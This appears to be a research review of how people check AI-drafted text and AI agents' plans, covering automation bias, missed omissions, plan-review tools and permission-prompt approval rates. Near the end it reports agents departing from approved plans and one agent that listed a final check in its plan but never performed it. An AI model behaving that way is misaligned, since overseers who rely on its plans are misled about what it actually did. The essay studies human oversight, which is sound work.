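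Companies often try to prevent escalation by giving the second decision to someone new. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, found that this can fail if the newcomer feels connected to the first person. They told 55 students about someone who had invested in a division that then did badly. Students who had imagined that person's thoughts and feelings put more new money into the division than those who had tried to stay objective (*d* = 0.58). In another experiment, with 33 economics students, those who first wrote about a time they had worked with others invested more in a stranger's failing choice than those who wrote about working alone. These experiments are small, and the disappointing replications of Staw's work are another reason for caution. But the findings raise the possibility that a manager who spends an hour working out a rota with a friendly chatbot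 will come to feel some loyalty to the result.

### When a stranger's plan becomes one's own

People who didn't write a plan aren't necessarily good critics of it. Managers and engineers use the phrase "not invented here" when a group rejects an idea because it came from outside. Someone who does this can look like a tough critic without having found anything wrong. In Trouche and colleagues' study, participants rejected more than 40% of their own correct arguments when they believed a stranger had written them. In Nikolova and colleagues' surveys, people rated identical slogans as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. The manager could reject the AI's good plan for sick leave and go back to last year's rota, which had no such plan.

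The opposite danger is that people come to treat a plan they didn't write as their own. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch a person's choice, then ask them to explain it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with choices between faces, and other researchers have since done so with financial decisions. Trouche and colleagues describe a 2012 version in which people rated how far they agreed with moral statements, such as that it is wrong to do something that might harm the innocent. The researchers then reversed some of the answers by sleight of hand. More than half of the participants often missed the switch, and they gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had first said.

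If people can defend a moral position they never held, the manager can surely defend a limit on leave that she did approve. No one needs to trick her, because she really did sign the rota. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, the people who rejected their own arguments were also sticking to answers they had never given, only because the screen attributed those answers to them. Loyalty to a supposed earlier choice may therefore explain some of what looks like criticism of a stranger. But loyalty alone can't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

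This may not happen quickly or to everyone. In choice-blindness experiments, people believe they made the choice, whereas the manager knows at first that an AI drafted her rota, even if she later confuses its ideas with her own. About half of Trouche and colleagues' participants noticed the switch, more than the researchers had expected from earlier experiments. Those who had solved the problem correctly noticed more often, so people who have thought something through may be harder to mislead about what they decided. In Chi and colleagues' trial, people felt no more ownership of their AI-written goals after two weeks than at the start, but they'd had no say in those goals.

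An AI draft is therefore likely to improve scrutiny only while the reader treats it as a stranger's proposal and has some reason to question it. The benefit fades as the manager signs the plan, explains it to her staff and spends January making it work. It may never appear if she assumes from the start that the software is right. If she waits until the end of the month to examine the rota, she will be judging a plan she has already defended several times. A colleague who had no part in it would probably find more to object to, though some of the objections would be wrong.

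### The same plan under three labels

Researchers could test this by having people review their own plans and varying who they are told wrote them. Each participant would write a rota from a brief containing a dozen constraints, including a training week for temps. A week later, after software had put all the rotas into the same plain format, participants would review their own rota. The researchers would tell a third of them that they had written it, a third that a colleague had, and a third that an AI had. Since every constraint is in the brief, the researchers could count how many real flaws each person found. They should also count the sound steps that people wrongly rejected, because otherwise someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

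| If this affects reviewers | Real flaws found | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards their own work | Fewest when the label says "yours" | Similar under all three labels |
| Dislike of outside ideas | Similar under all three labels | More when the label says "colleague" or "AI" |
| Deference to machines | Fewer for "AI" than for "colleague" | Fewer for "AI" than for "colleague" |

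The experiment would take 528 people if its groups were as large as those Chi and colleagues needed. Some would recognise their own rota despite its false label. The main analysis should still include them, since dropping them would remove many of the best reasoners from two of the three groups.

Several studies contain parts of this design. Trouche and colleagues relabelled people's own work as another participant's, but never as an AI's. Nikolova and colleagues used an AI label, but asked people for opinions rather than to find mistakes. The test that Mercier and Sperber describe used only strong arguments, so it couldn't show whether distrust helps people find flaws.

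A fourth group would show whether the benefit of distance wears off. These participants would also get their own rota back with an AI's name on it, but before looking for flaws, they would approve it and spend ten minutes explaining it to someone who had to work the shifts. If they found fewer flaws than people who reviewed an "AI" rota straight away, adopting the plan would be the likely cause.

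## How a finished draft reduces checking

People judge a stranger's argument more harshly than their own, but mainly when they have a reason to doubt it. A complete, well-written draft from a system that is usually right gives readers few such reasons. They also see a solution before they have thought of one themselves, and they can't tell from the draft what is missing.

### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

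More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four replies contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

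In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors handled AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of these flawed replies. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed reply unedited, so at least a fifth edited each one but left the error in.

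Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. The study shows that doctors who review AI drafts can miss most of the serious errors. It doesn't show that the drafts made doctors less careful, because doctors also make mistakes when they write from scratch, and no comparison group wrote its own replies or reviewed a colleague's. Some participants may also have read less closely than they would at work, since the patients were fictional. Other experiments give a better idea of why reviewers miss errors.

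### Anchoring on the first proposal

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first proposal. If the AI's rota has three temporary workers, the support desk manager may wonder whether two or four would be better, but she is unlikely to consider none or eight.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 312 people to estimate quantities and showed them a number, the anchor, either before or after the relevant information. Each estimate's score is its distance from the anchor divided by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 50, those scores would correspond to estimates of about 76 and 84. The paper gives the effect size as *d* = 0.52, but the averages and spreads it reports imply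 about 0.8.

The experiment suggests that a draft will influence the manager more if she reads it before looking at last January's call figures. But it didn't involve AI or plans, and both groups saw an anchor, so it can't show how much better people would do without one.

The evidence from AI drafts themselves is thinner. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studies beginners editing AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. One participant noticed that the draft for a scene from the film *Tangled* left out a character hiding behind some clothes, and added it, but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. In another case, the description of a diagram said a circle was around the centre of a whole neuron when it was around the centre of one part. These are individual cases, and nobody knows what the same people would have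 written without a draft, but they show that someone can improve a draft while accepting its way of describing things.

A draft can also steer attention towards some considerations and away from others. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which people answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. The analyses helped overall, raising accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but every AI model except one also did some harm. Some participants changed their minds after fixing on a detail that the analysis emphasised, or after it made one bad outcome especially vivid. Having already committed to their own answer did not fully protect them. If a whole page of the AI's rota covers what to do when staff are ill, the manager may check that page closely and feel that she has checked the whole plan.

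### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what the output leaves out. Unlike anchoring, which even a random number can cause, automation bias depends on people expecting the machine to be right.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this, run at the Wharton School with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

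In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and an obvious but wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

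| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and giving correct answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

People who had the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

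Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to help them think. The 79.8% figure overstates the effect. People chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so on the puzzles they found hardest. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give unaided, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. The random comparison in the table avoids both problems. In that comparison, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including the nearly half on which people didn't consult it. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, the loss on the rest was about 27 points.

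The experiments also recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought, so someone who worked carefully through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. The third experiment tested a remedy by giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without the money or feedback, and they followed its correct answers slightly more often. People can evidently become more discerning without becoming more suspicious of all advice. But even these participants accepted most of the wrong answers,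 and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The manager won't get such immediate feedback, because she'll find out whether the rota works only in January, long after she has signed it.

The research is less directly relevant to management than Wharton Executive Education (2026) implies in presenting it as important for anyone who manages people. The puzzles have one right answer and are designed to mislead. A staffing plan has no single right answer, so a bad one is harder to recognise, which could make managers more tempted to defer to the AI. However, an experienced manager knows much more about staffing than most people know about trick puzzles.

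### Fluent text and finished-looking work

Readers may mistake a text that is easy to read and understand for a good one, since careful people often write clearly. Language models write clearly whether or not the content is sound, so clear writing is a less useful clue to the quality of their drafts.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people edit AI text when they have a reason to improve it. The researchers asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each. Some received published, human-written abstracts, and others received ones GPT-4o had written for the same papers. Only some participants were told where their abstracts came from. Three reviewers then judged each edited abstract. The researchers picked one of each participant's abstracts at random and paid the participant an extra $15 if at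 least two reviewers had accepted it.

Among people who didn't know the source, those editing AI-written abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters than those editing human-written ones. They also rated the abstracts as more readable, at 73.0 out of 100 compared with 67.9. When people knew the source, the difference in editing disappeared, mostly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts. Knowing that an AI had written the text hardly affected how much they edited it. This is another reason to doubt that labeling a plan "AI-drafted" will make people check it.

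Fewer edits don't necessarily mean worse scrutiny. Reviewers accepted the AI-written and human-written abstracts at similar rates, so the AI's text may have needed less work. The researchers also hadn't planted any mistakes. A stronger test would be to put the same factual error into a polished text and a clumsy one and compare how many readers catch it in each.

A large set of usage data suggests that people also question AI less when its output looks finished. The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), in which "fluency" means skill at using AI, analysed 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They came from one week in January 2026, although a footnote gives the year as 2025. Anthropic used another AI model to search each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude made an "artifact", such as a document, a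 piece of code or an interactive tool.

| What users did | Difference when Claude made an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

When Claude produced an artifact, users gave it more direction before and during the work but examined the result less. In general, users who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Conversations with artifacts had more refinement, yet less questioning. Users seem to have spent the extra exchanges telling Claude what they wanted.

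The differences are small, and Anthropic warns that they may not mean people checked less. Users might have run the code, tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, none of which would appear in the conversation. Their needs may also have differed, since factual accuracy matters less in the layout of a web page than in a legal analysis. Checking outside the conversation is a more plausible explanation for code than for plans. A programmer can run a new function in seconds, but the manager can't test the January rota until January. She could show it to a colleague, but the data wouldn't show whether people like her do that.

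### What the draft leaves out

The manager's rota is missing the training week, and such omissions seem to be common in AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of clinical notes that AI systems wrote from recorded consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all the errors. AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar weakness. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations that also tested drafts from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, according to C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*.

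People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts accounted for 56% of the discrepancies. Some of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a short note can't record everything. But the manager's own rota might not have been complete either.

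It is also unclear whether people are worse at spotting omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. Only five of the 20 caught the missed ketoacidosis, but the study had only four errors, so small differences mean little. The doctors could also notice gaps by comparing the reply with the patient's message, which included the symptoms that the reply ignored. The people editing audio descriptions could compare them with the film. The manager has nothing to compare her rota with that mentions training, so she has to remember it unprompted. None of the experiments discussed here tests that harder case.

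A second AI could check the draft, but Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers are worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. They took accurate clinical notes and made flawed copies, each with a fact removed, added or altered. They then tested whether an AI model that had read the transcript would score the flawed copy below the accurate one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Across eight versions of the checker, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for missing ones. These tests used inexpensive settings that didn't let the model reason before answering. Still, Fox and colleagues think the main difficulty is that a question like "is anything missing?" doesn't point the model to any specific text.

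One solution was to have the AI list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note, so that it checked for specific facts instead of searching for whatever was missing. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate notes. Another, which did everything in a single step and had room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion paper, reports that this second version did better on the most serious omissions, catching 58.9% of them. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

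The method also needs a record of what the draft should contain. A consultation has a transcript, but the manager's only record is the paragraph she typed, which doesn't mention training, so an AI could compare every line of the rota with it and find nothing wrong. It might do better to ask her what new staff must do before they take calls.

### What workers say about their own checking

Laboratory tasks can't show how often people examine AI output in their jobs. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically during 555 of them (59%).

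People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if 60% of people at one level of confidence reported it, about 43% would at the next level up. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's work, reported more critical thinking. General trust in AI made no detectable difference after accounting for these judgements about the particular task.

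The workers' explanations suggest that uncritical use doesn't always come from misplaced trust. Trust in the AI was the most common reason, mentioned by 83 people, but 55 thought the task too trivial to need much thought and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said that using AI to save time left little room to think about the result. Another 58 found the answers hard to inspect, for example because they didn't know the subject. A few people considered checking someone else's job, including one who wrote marketing campaigns and left verification to another part of the team. That is dangerous unless the others do check, instead of assuming that the writer already has.

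These are self-reports, so they can't show whether people found the flaws in what the AI gave them. A worker who read a document twice and missed its central mistake could truthfully say she had thought critically, while someone who spotted it at a glance might not think that worth mentioning. The survey also can't show that AI made people less critical, because it didn't measure how they did the same tasks without it. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused doing less work with doing less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. They also say that their analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. People may check less because they are confident, or they may have become confident by repeatedly checking similar work and finding it sound.

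### When a laxer reviewer still lets fewer flaws through

Less checking doesn't always lead to worse results. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, while people without it got 46%. The chatbot was wrong about half the time and people accepted most of its mistakes, but they gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

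The share of plans that are flawed and still get through is *p*(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of drafts with a flaw and *c* is the share of those flaws that the reviewer catches. In Biro's study, *p* was 4 out of 18, or 22%, and *c* was about a third, so about 15% of replies went out with an error. The researchers chose how many drafts would be flawed, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in a real inbox. To judge whether AI drafting made things worse, they would also need to know how often doctors make serious errors in replies they write themselves.

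A better drafter can make up for a laxer reviewer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the plans drafted by a company's staff have a flaw, and managers catch 60% of the flawed plans. When an AI drafts the plans, only 15% have a flaw, but the managers relax and catch only 40% of those. The share of plans approved with a flaw still falls, from 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% to 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%. It would rise above 12% only if the managers caught fewer than 20% of the AI's flawed plans. If fewer than 12% of the AI's drafts had a flaw, the company would approve fewer flawed plans than before even if nobody checked the drafts.

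Reviewers may also relax because the drafts improve. Biro and colleagues wrote of their doctors that "automation complacency increases with reliability". A manager who has read 40 sound plans in a row expects another. So *c* can fall as *p* falls, and a company that assumes its reviewers will stay as alert as they were with worse drafts will overestimate its gain from better ones.

The formula also counts every flaw equally, which is a serious problem when a few do far more harm than the rest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drafts contain a grave flaw, whether a person or the AI writes them, but the AI's drafts contain fewer minor flaws. A minor flaw costs the company $200 and a grave one $50,000.

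| Invented figures, per 1,000 plans | Colleagues draft, managers catch 60% | AI drafts, managers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws that get through | 116 of 290 | 84 of 140 |
| Grave flaws that get through | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All flaws that get through | 120 | 90 |
| Total cost | $223,200 | $316,800 |

The company lets a quarter fewer flaws through but loses 42% more money. It might not notice for a long time, since two extra disasters in 1,000 plans could easily look like bad luck, while the drop in minor mistakes would be obvious. The result would be different if the AI also made fewer grave errors, so a company needs to measure those separately, which takes many more plans because grave errors are rare.

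A second problem arises when the drafter and the reviewer make the same mistakes, because *c* depends on which flaws the drafts contain as well as on how careful the reviewer is. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that people find most natural, which is partly why so few people rejected them. Suppose that 100 of the AI's 150 flawed plans rest on an assumption that the managers share, for example that customers will be as patient in January as they were in November. The managers catch none of those and 40% of the other 50, so 130 flawed plans get through, compared with 120 when colleagues wrote the drafts. If the company had tested the managers by planting wrong dates and missing shifts, it would have measured a catch rate of 40% and been falsely reassured.

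A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws the first one misses. If each independently caught 40% of the flaws, both would miss 36%, and 54 of the 150 flawed plans would get through. If they always missed the same flaws, 90 would still get through. When the second reviewer is another AI, Fox and colleagues' results suggest that it will catch many of a draft's errors but far fewer of its omissions.

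## How people review the plans of AI agents

Someone who reviews an AI agent's plan has only a forecast of what the agent will do, whereas a doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply can read the finished text. The agent hasn't yet moved any money or changed any code, so the reviewer can object without having to undo anything, but also has no result to inspect. Recent studies, mostly of programmers, have looked at how well people judge such plans, how much of them they read and how often they reject them.

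### Telling flawed plans from good ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of an agent's plans to trust. It analysed results from 248 participants recruited online. Each participant handled six everyday requests with an AI assistant, which wrote a step-by-step plan for each and then carried it out in a simulation.

Some participants could rewrite, add, delete or split the steps of the plan, while others had to accept it as it was. Some could also correct the assistant's actions one by one as it worked, while others could only accept the outcome. There was one group for each of the four combinations. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, and counted participants' trust as correct if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

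| Request | Assistant's original plan | People whose trust was correct, across the four groups | Right outcome when people could change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 75–85% | 6% |

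Participants seem to have trusted almost everything. A person who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have judged half of them correctly, and the average in the trial was also 50%. Being able to edit a plan didn't help people judge it, and for the alarms it made their judgement slightly worse.

The results for the flawed plans aren't quite as bad as they look, because the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw. People who trusted it had some reason to, although the researchers counted them as wrong. By contrast, the plan for the trip to Japan got full marks, but the assistant then tended to pick an itinerary that contradicted the request.

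The currency exchange is the clearest test because the original plan always failed. The plan put two trades into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it made one trade and skipped the other. A tutorial had explained this rule, but to spot the flaw, people had to remember it while reading a plan that covered everything the customer had asked for. The support desk manager faces the same difficulty with the missing training week.

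Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They improved the currency plan a little, raising its average mark from 2.0 to about 2.4 and the share of right outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%. But they made all three good plans worse. For the alarms, the two groups that couldn't edit got the right outcome 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the two groups that could. People used the button for deleting steps 394 times and the one for splitting steps, which the currency plan needed, only 126 times.

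Editing also made the work more demanding and frustrating. It lowered people's confidence in the plans overall, but they were no better at telling which plans were flawed. People who damaged a plan and still trusted it may have been lenient because the changes were their own, as research on authors would predict. But He and colleagues didn't measure ownership, and these people may not have noticed the damage.

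The researchers suspect that the plans' clear, logical layout misled people. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The stakes were also low, since a good plan or a correct outcome earned a bonus of only five pence. Participants were reviewing plans for somebody else's requests, so they couldn't compare the plans with their own wishes. The request for flights mentioned a meeting next Wednesday but asked to fly out and back tomorrow, and a real traveller would know whether that was a mistake.

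GPT-3.5 wrote the plans, and OpenAI has long since replaced it with far better models. A current agent would be unlikely to lose a trade because two trades shared a step, so the trial is poor evidence of how often today's plans are flawed. It is more useful as evidence about readers, who haven't improved as the models have. If flaws are now rarer, automation bias may even make readers less alert to them.

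### Choosing the more helpful plan

People also struggle to judge plans they are about to carry out themselves. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions using plans from four language models. For each of the 300 questions, participants saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. The researchers then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and scored each plan by how quickly and accurately people answered with it, after adjusting for differences in skill.

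The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These figures may be low partly because only about seven people tried each plan on average, which makes it easy to mistake the worse plan for the better one. That problem doesn't affect another comparison, in which participants generally did about as well with the plan they had turned down as with the one they had picked.

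People preferred shorter plans. For trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and for maths they preferred plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because these looked more orderly. These features mostly didn't make plans more helpful, although shorter plans did help with trivia. In one case, everyone chose a neatly structured maths plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct one that ended with a pointless instruction to round the result.

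Other flaws appeared only when people followed the plan. For a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, most people preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Five people who followed the first plan searched for its phrase and reached the page for *John Carter*, which did not help them answer the question. Both instructions had looked reasonable, and nobody could have known which results the search engine would return.

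Models from 2024 or earlier wrote these plans for people to follow. An agent carrying out its own plan may fail at different steps. Still, someone reading an agent's plan faces a similar problem, because she can check whether the steps make sense but can't easily foresee what will happen when the agent tries them. The finding also matters for training, because companies commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers. Balepur and colleagues argue that this can produce plans that look helpful but aren't.

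### How much of a plan developers read

Participants in an experiment are paid to look at the plan, but developers at work decide for themselves how much to read. Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans they get from coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. One would read a page at most, and once lost half an hour during a software release because of a section they had skipped.

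Five of the ten practitioners had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the result instead. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Checking the result is still scrutiny, and it suits software because a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. It suits a support desk less well, because if a plan leaves the phones unanswered in January, the manager can't undo that afterward.

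When they did read a plan, the practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, which is easier than checking whether its proposal would work. One received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

The practitioners put more effort into planning when a task was large, unfamiliar or sensitive. Several had also found ways to cope with plans that were hard to review. One wrote comments directly in the plan file and told the agent to look for them. Another let the agent revise a plan once and then edited it by hand.

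### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues used the interviews to design Waypoint. They assumed that people would read selectively and tried to direct their attention to what matters. A Waypoint plan lists the agent's assumptions and whether the agent found evidence for each one in the code. It also lists the main decisions, with the alternatives the agent rejected, and the checks the work should pass at each stage. Technical detail stays hidden until the reader opens it. Readers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or change the text.

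Sixteen developers tried Waypoint on Karakeep, a bookmark manager whose code none of them knew. They planned two new features, one for recovering deleted bookmarks and one for arranging bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for the other. They worked on each plan until they believed an agent could carry it out reliably on its own.

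Developers made 83 separate interventions with Waypoint and 54 with ordinary plan mode.

| What developers did | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrected or added to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Set limits on how the agent should build it | 6 | 7 |
| Asked for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Asked for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Asked for changes to the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
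| Gave instructions about the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

Eight of the Waypoint interventions were endorsements, which hardly count as scrutiny. But developers using Waypoint also made more of the most valuable kinds of intervention. They asked for tests or evidence, or changed what the software should do, 35 times, compared with 13 in ordinary plan mode. In ordinary plan mode, more of the developers' requests were about making the plan readable. Review was still inconsistent, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer didn't intervene at all.

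The extra scrutiny took time. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, although both figures include waiting for the agent to make revisions. There were 21 rounds of revision both with and without Waypoint, so developers using it seem to have raised more points in each round.

Afterwards, the developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their willingness at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for ordinary plan mode. They also said they trusted Waypoint more. Their scores on the closed-plan quiz didn't differ significantly between the two tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood each plan. But when they had to choose between the tools, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them the better understanding of what the agent would do.

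So Waypoint made people more willing to authorise a plan without clearly improving their understanding of it. This could be reasonable, because the developers had added requirements and tests, which may make a plan deserve more trust. Or the orderly format may only have reassured them. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't plant any flaws for people to find.

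Both results are also uncertain. With only sixteen people answering three questions, the study could easily have missed a real gain in understanding, and two of the questions were about Karakeep's code in general. The researchers also compared more than 20 ratings, so the modest rise in willingness (*p* = 0.035) could be due to chance.

After the sessions, Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans with no human involvement. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the features' expected behavior. Another 16 attempts without a plan also passed, so reviewing the plans could not have improved the scores. But the tests had gaps, and one agent working from an ordinary plan passed even though it stopped after the server code and never built the promised web and mobile parts.

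### Checking the plan in place of the code

Some of the practitioners skimmed the plan because they would read the code, but other developers do the reverse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, in July and August 2025. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. Some developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do, and checked it instead of the much longer code. "I just look at the plan," said one, who would mention anything they didn't like but didn't care what the agent did in between.

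This is tempting because reading an agent's code is hard work. The developers said that there was a lot of it, that they understood it less well than their own code, and that they had to reread it after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. One developer, who found it impractical to watch and judge every step when working fast, had switched to writing detailed requirements and specifications with the agent, followed by a list of tasks that it could "blindly follow".

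Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues making decisions in meetings relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Many developers were less strict with prototypes. Some deferred to the agent when the subject was new to them, and one admitted they usually had to trust the model about unfamiliar code libraries. People may check an agent's work least on the subjects they know least about, as with the workers who found AI answers hard to inspect.

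Reading the plan instead of the code works only if the agent does what it planned. Felder and colleagues tested this by tracking 51 developers' requests that had become part of accepted plans. Agents working from ordinary plans fulfilled 11 of 18, and those working from Waypoint plans fulfilled 31 of 33. The requests differed between the two tools, so the comparison is loose, but seven failures out of 18 is a lot for anyone who doesn't read the code. Felder and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who analyzed 16,991 attempts by programming agents and found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow.

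In one case, a developer asked for a final check of the finished work against every requirement. The agent put the check in the plan but never did it. Anyone relying on the plan would have wrongly believed that this safeguard was in place.

Skimming the plan and skipping the code are each defensible as long as they don't both happen to the same change. Both could easily happen in a team where one developer approves the plan and another reviews the code.

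### Approval rates in everyday use

Companies' usage figures cover many more decisions than these trials and interviews, but in much less detail. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, built an agent system called HULA for its own engineers. Engineers can refine both HULA's plan for a task and the code it produces, according to *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024). Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that engineers used the system on 663 pieces of work over two months. HULA produced a plan for 79% of them, and the engineers approved 82% of those plans.

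HULA then wrote code for 87% of the approved plans. About a quarter of this work became pull requests, which are formal proposals to add code to a shared project, and the company merged 59% of those. By these percentages, the engineers approved about 430 plans and the company used about 60 of the resulting changes, so approval of a plan was a poor sign that anyone would want the result. Perhaps the engineers approved doubtful plans because it took little effort to see what HULA would do with them, or perhaps the plans were fine and the code was bad.

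Users of Claude Code seem more demanding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a single action, such as running a command.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for a product change that would spare users most permission prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people approve the prompts carelessly. A rejection rate also doesn't show whether people rejected the right plans. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure as someone who rejected exactly the 39% that were flawed. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a rejection. The count may include cases where a Claude Code user liked a plan but sent the agent back to add a step.

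A better test of scrutiny uses an action that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to describe a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

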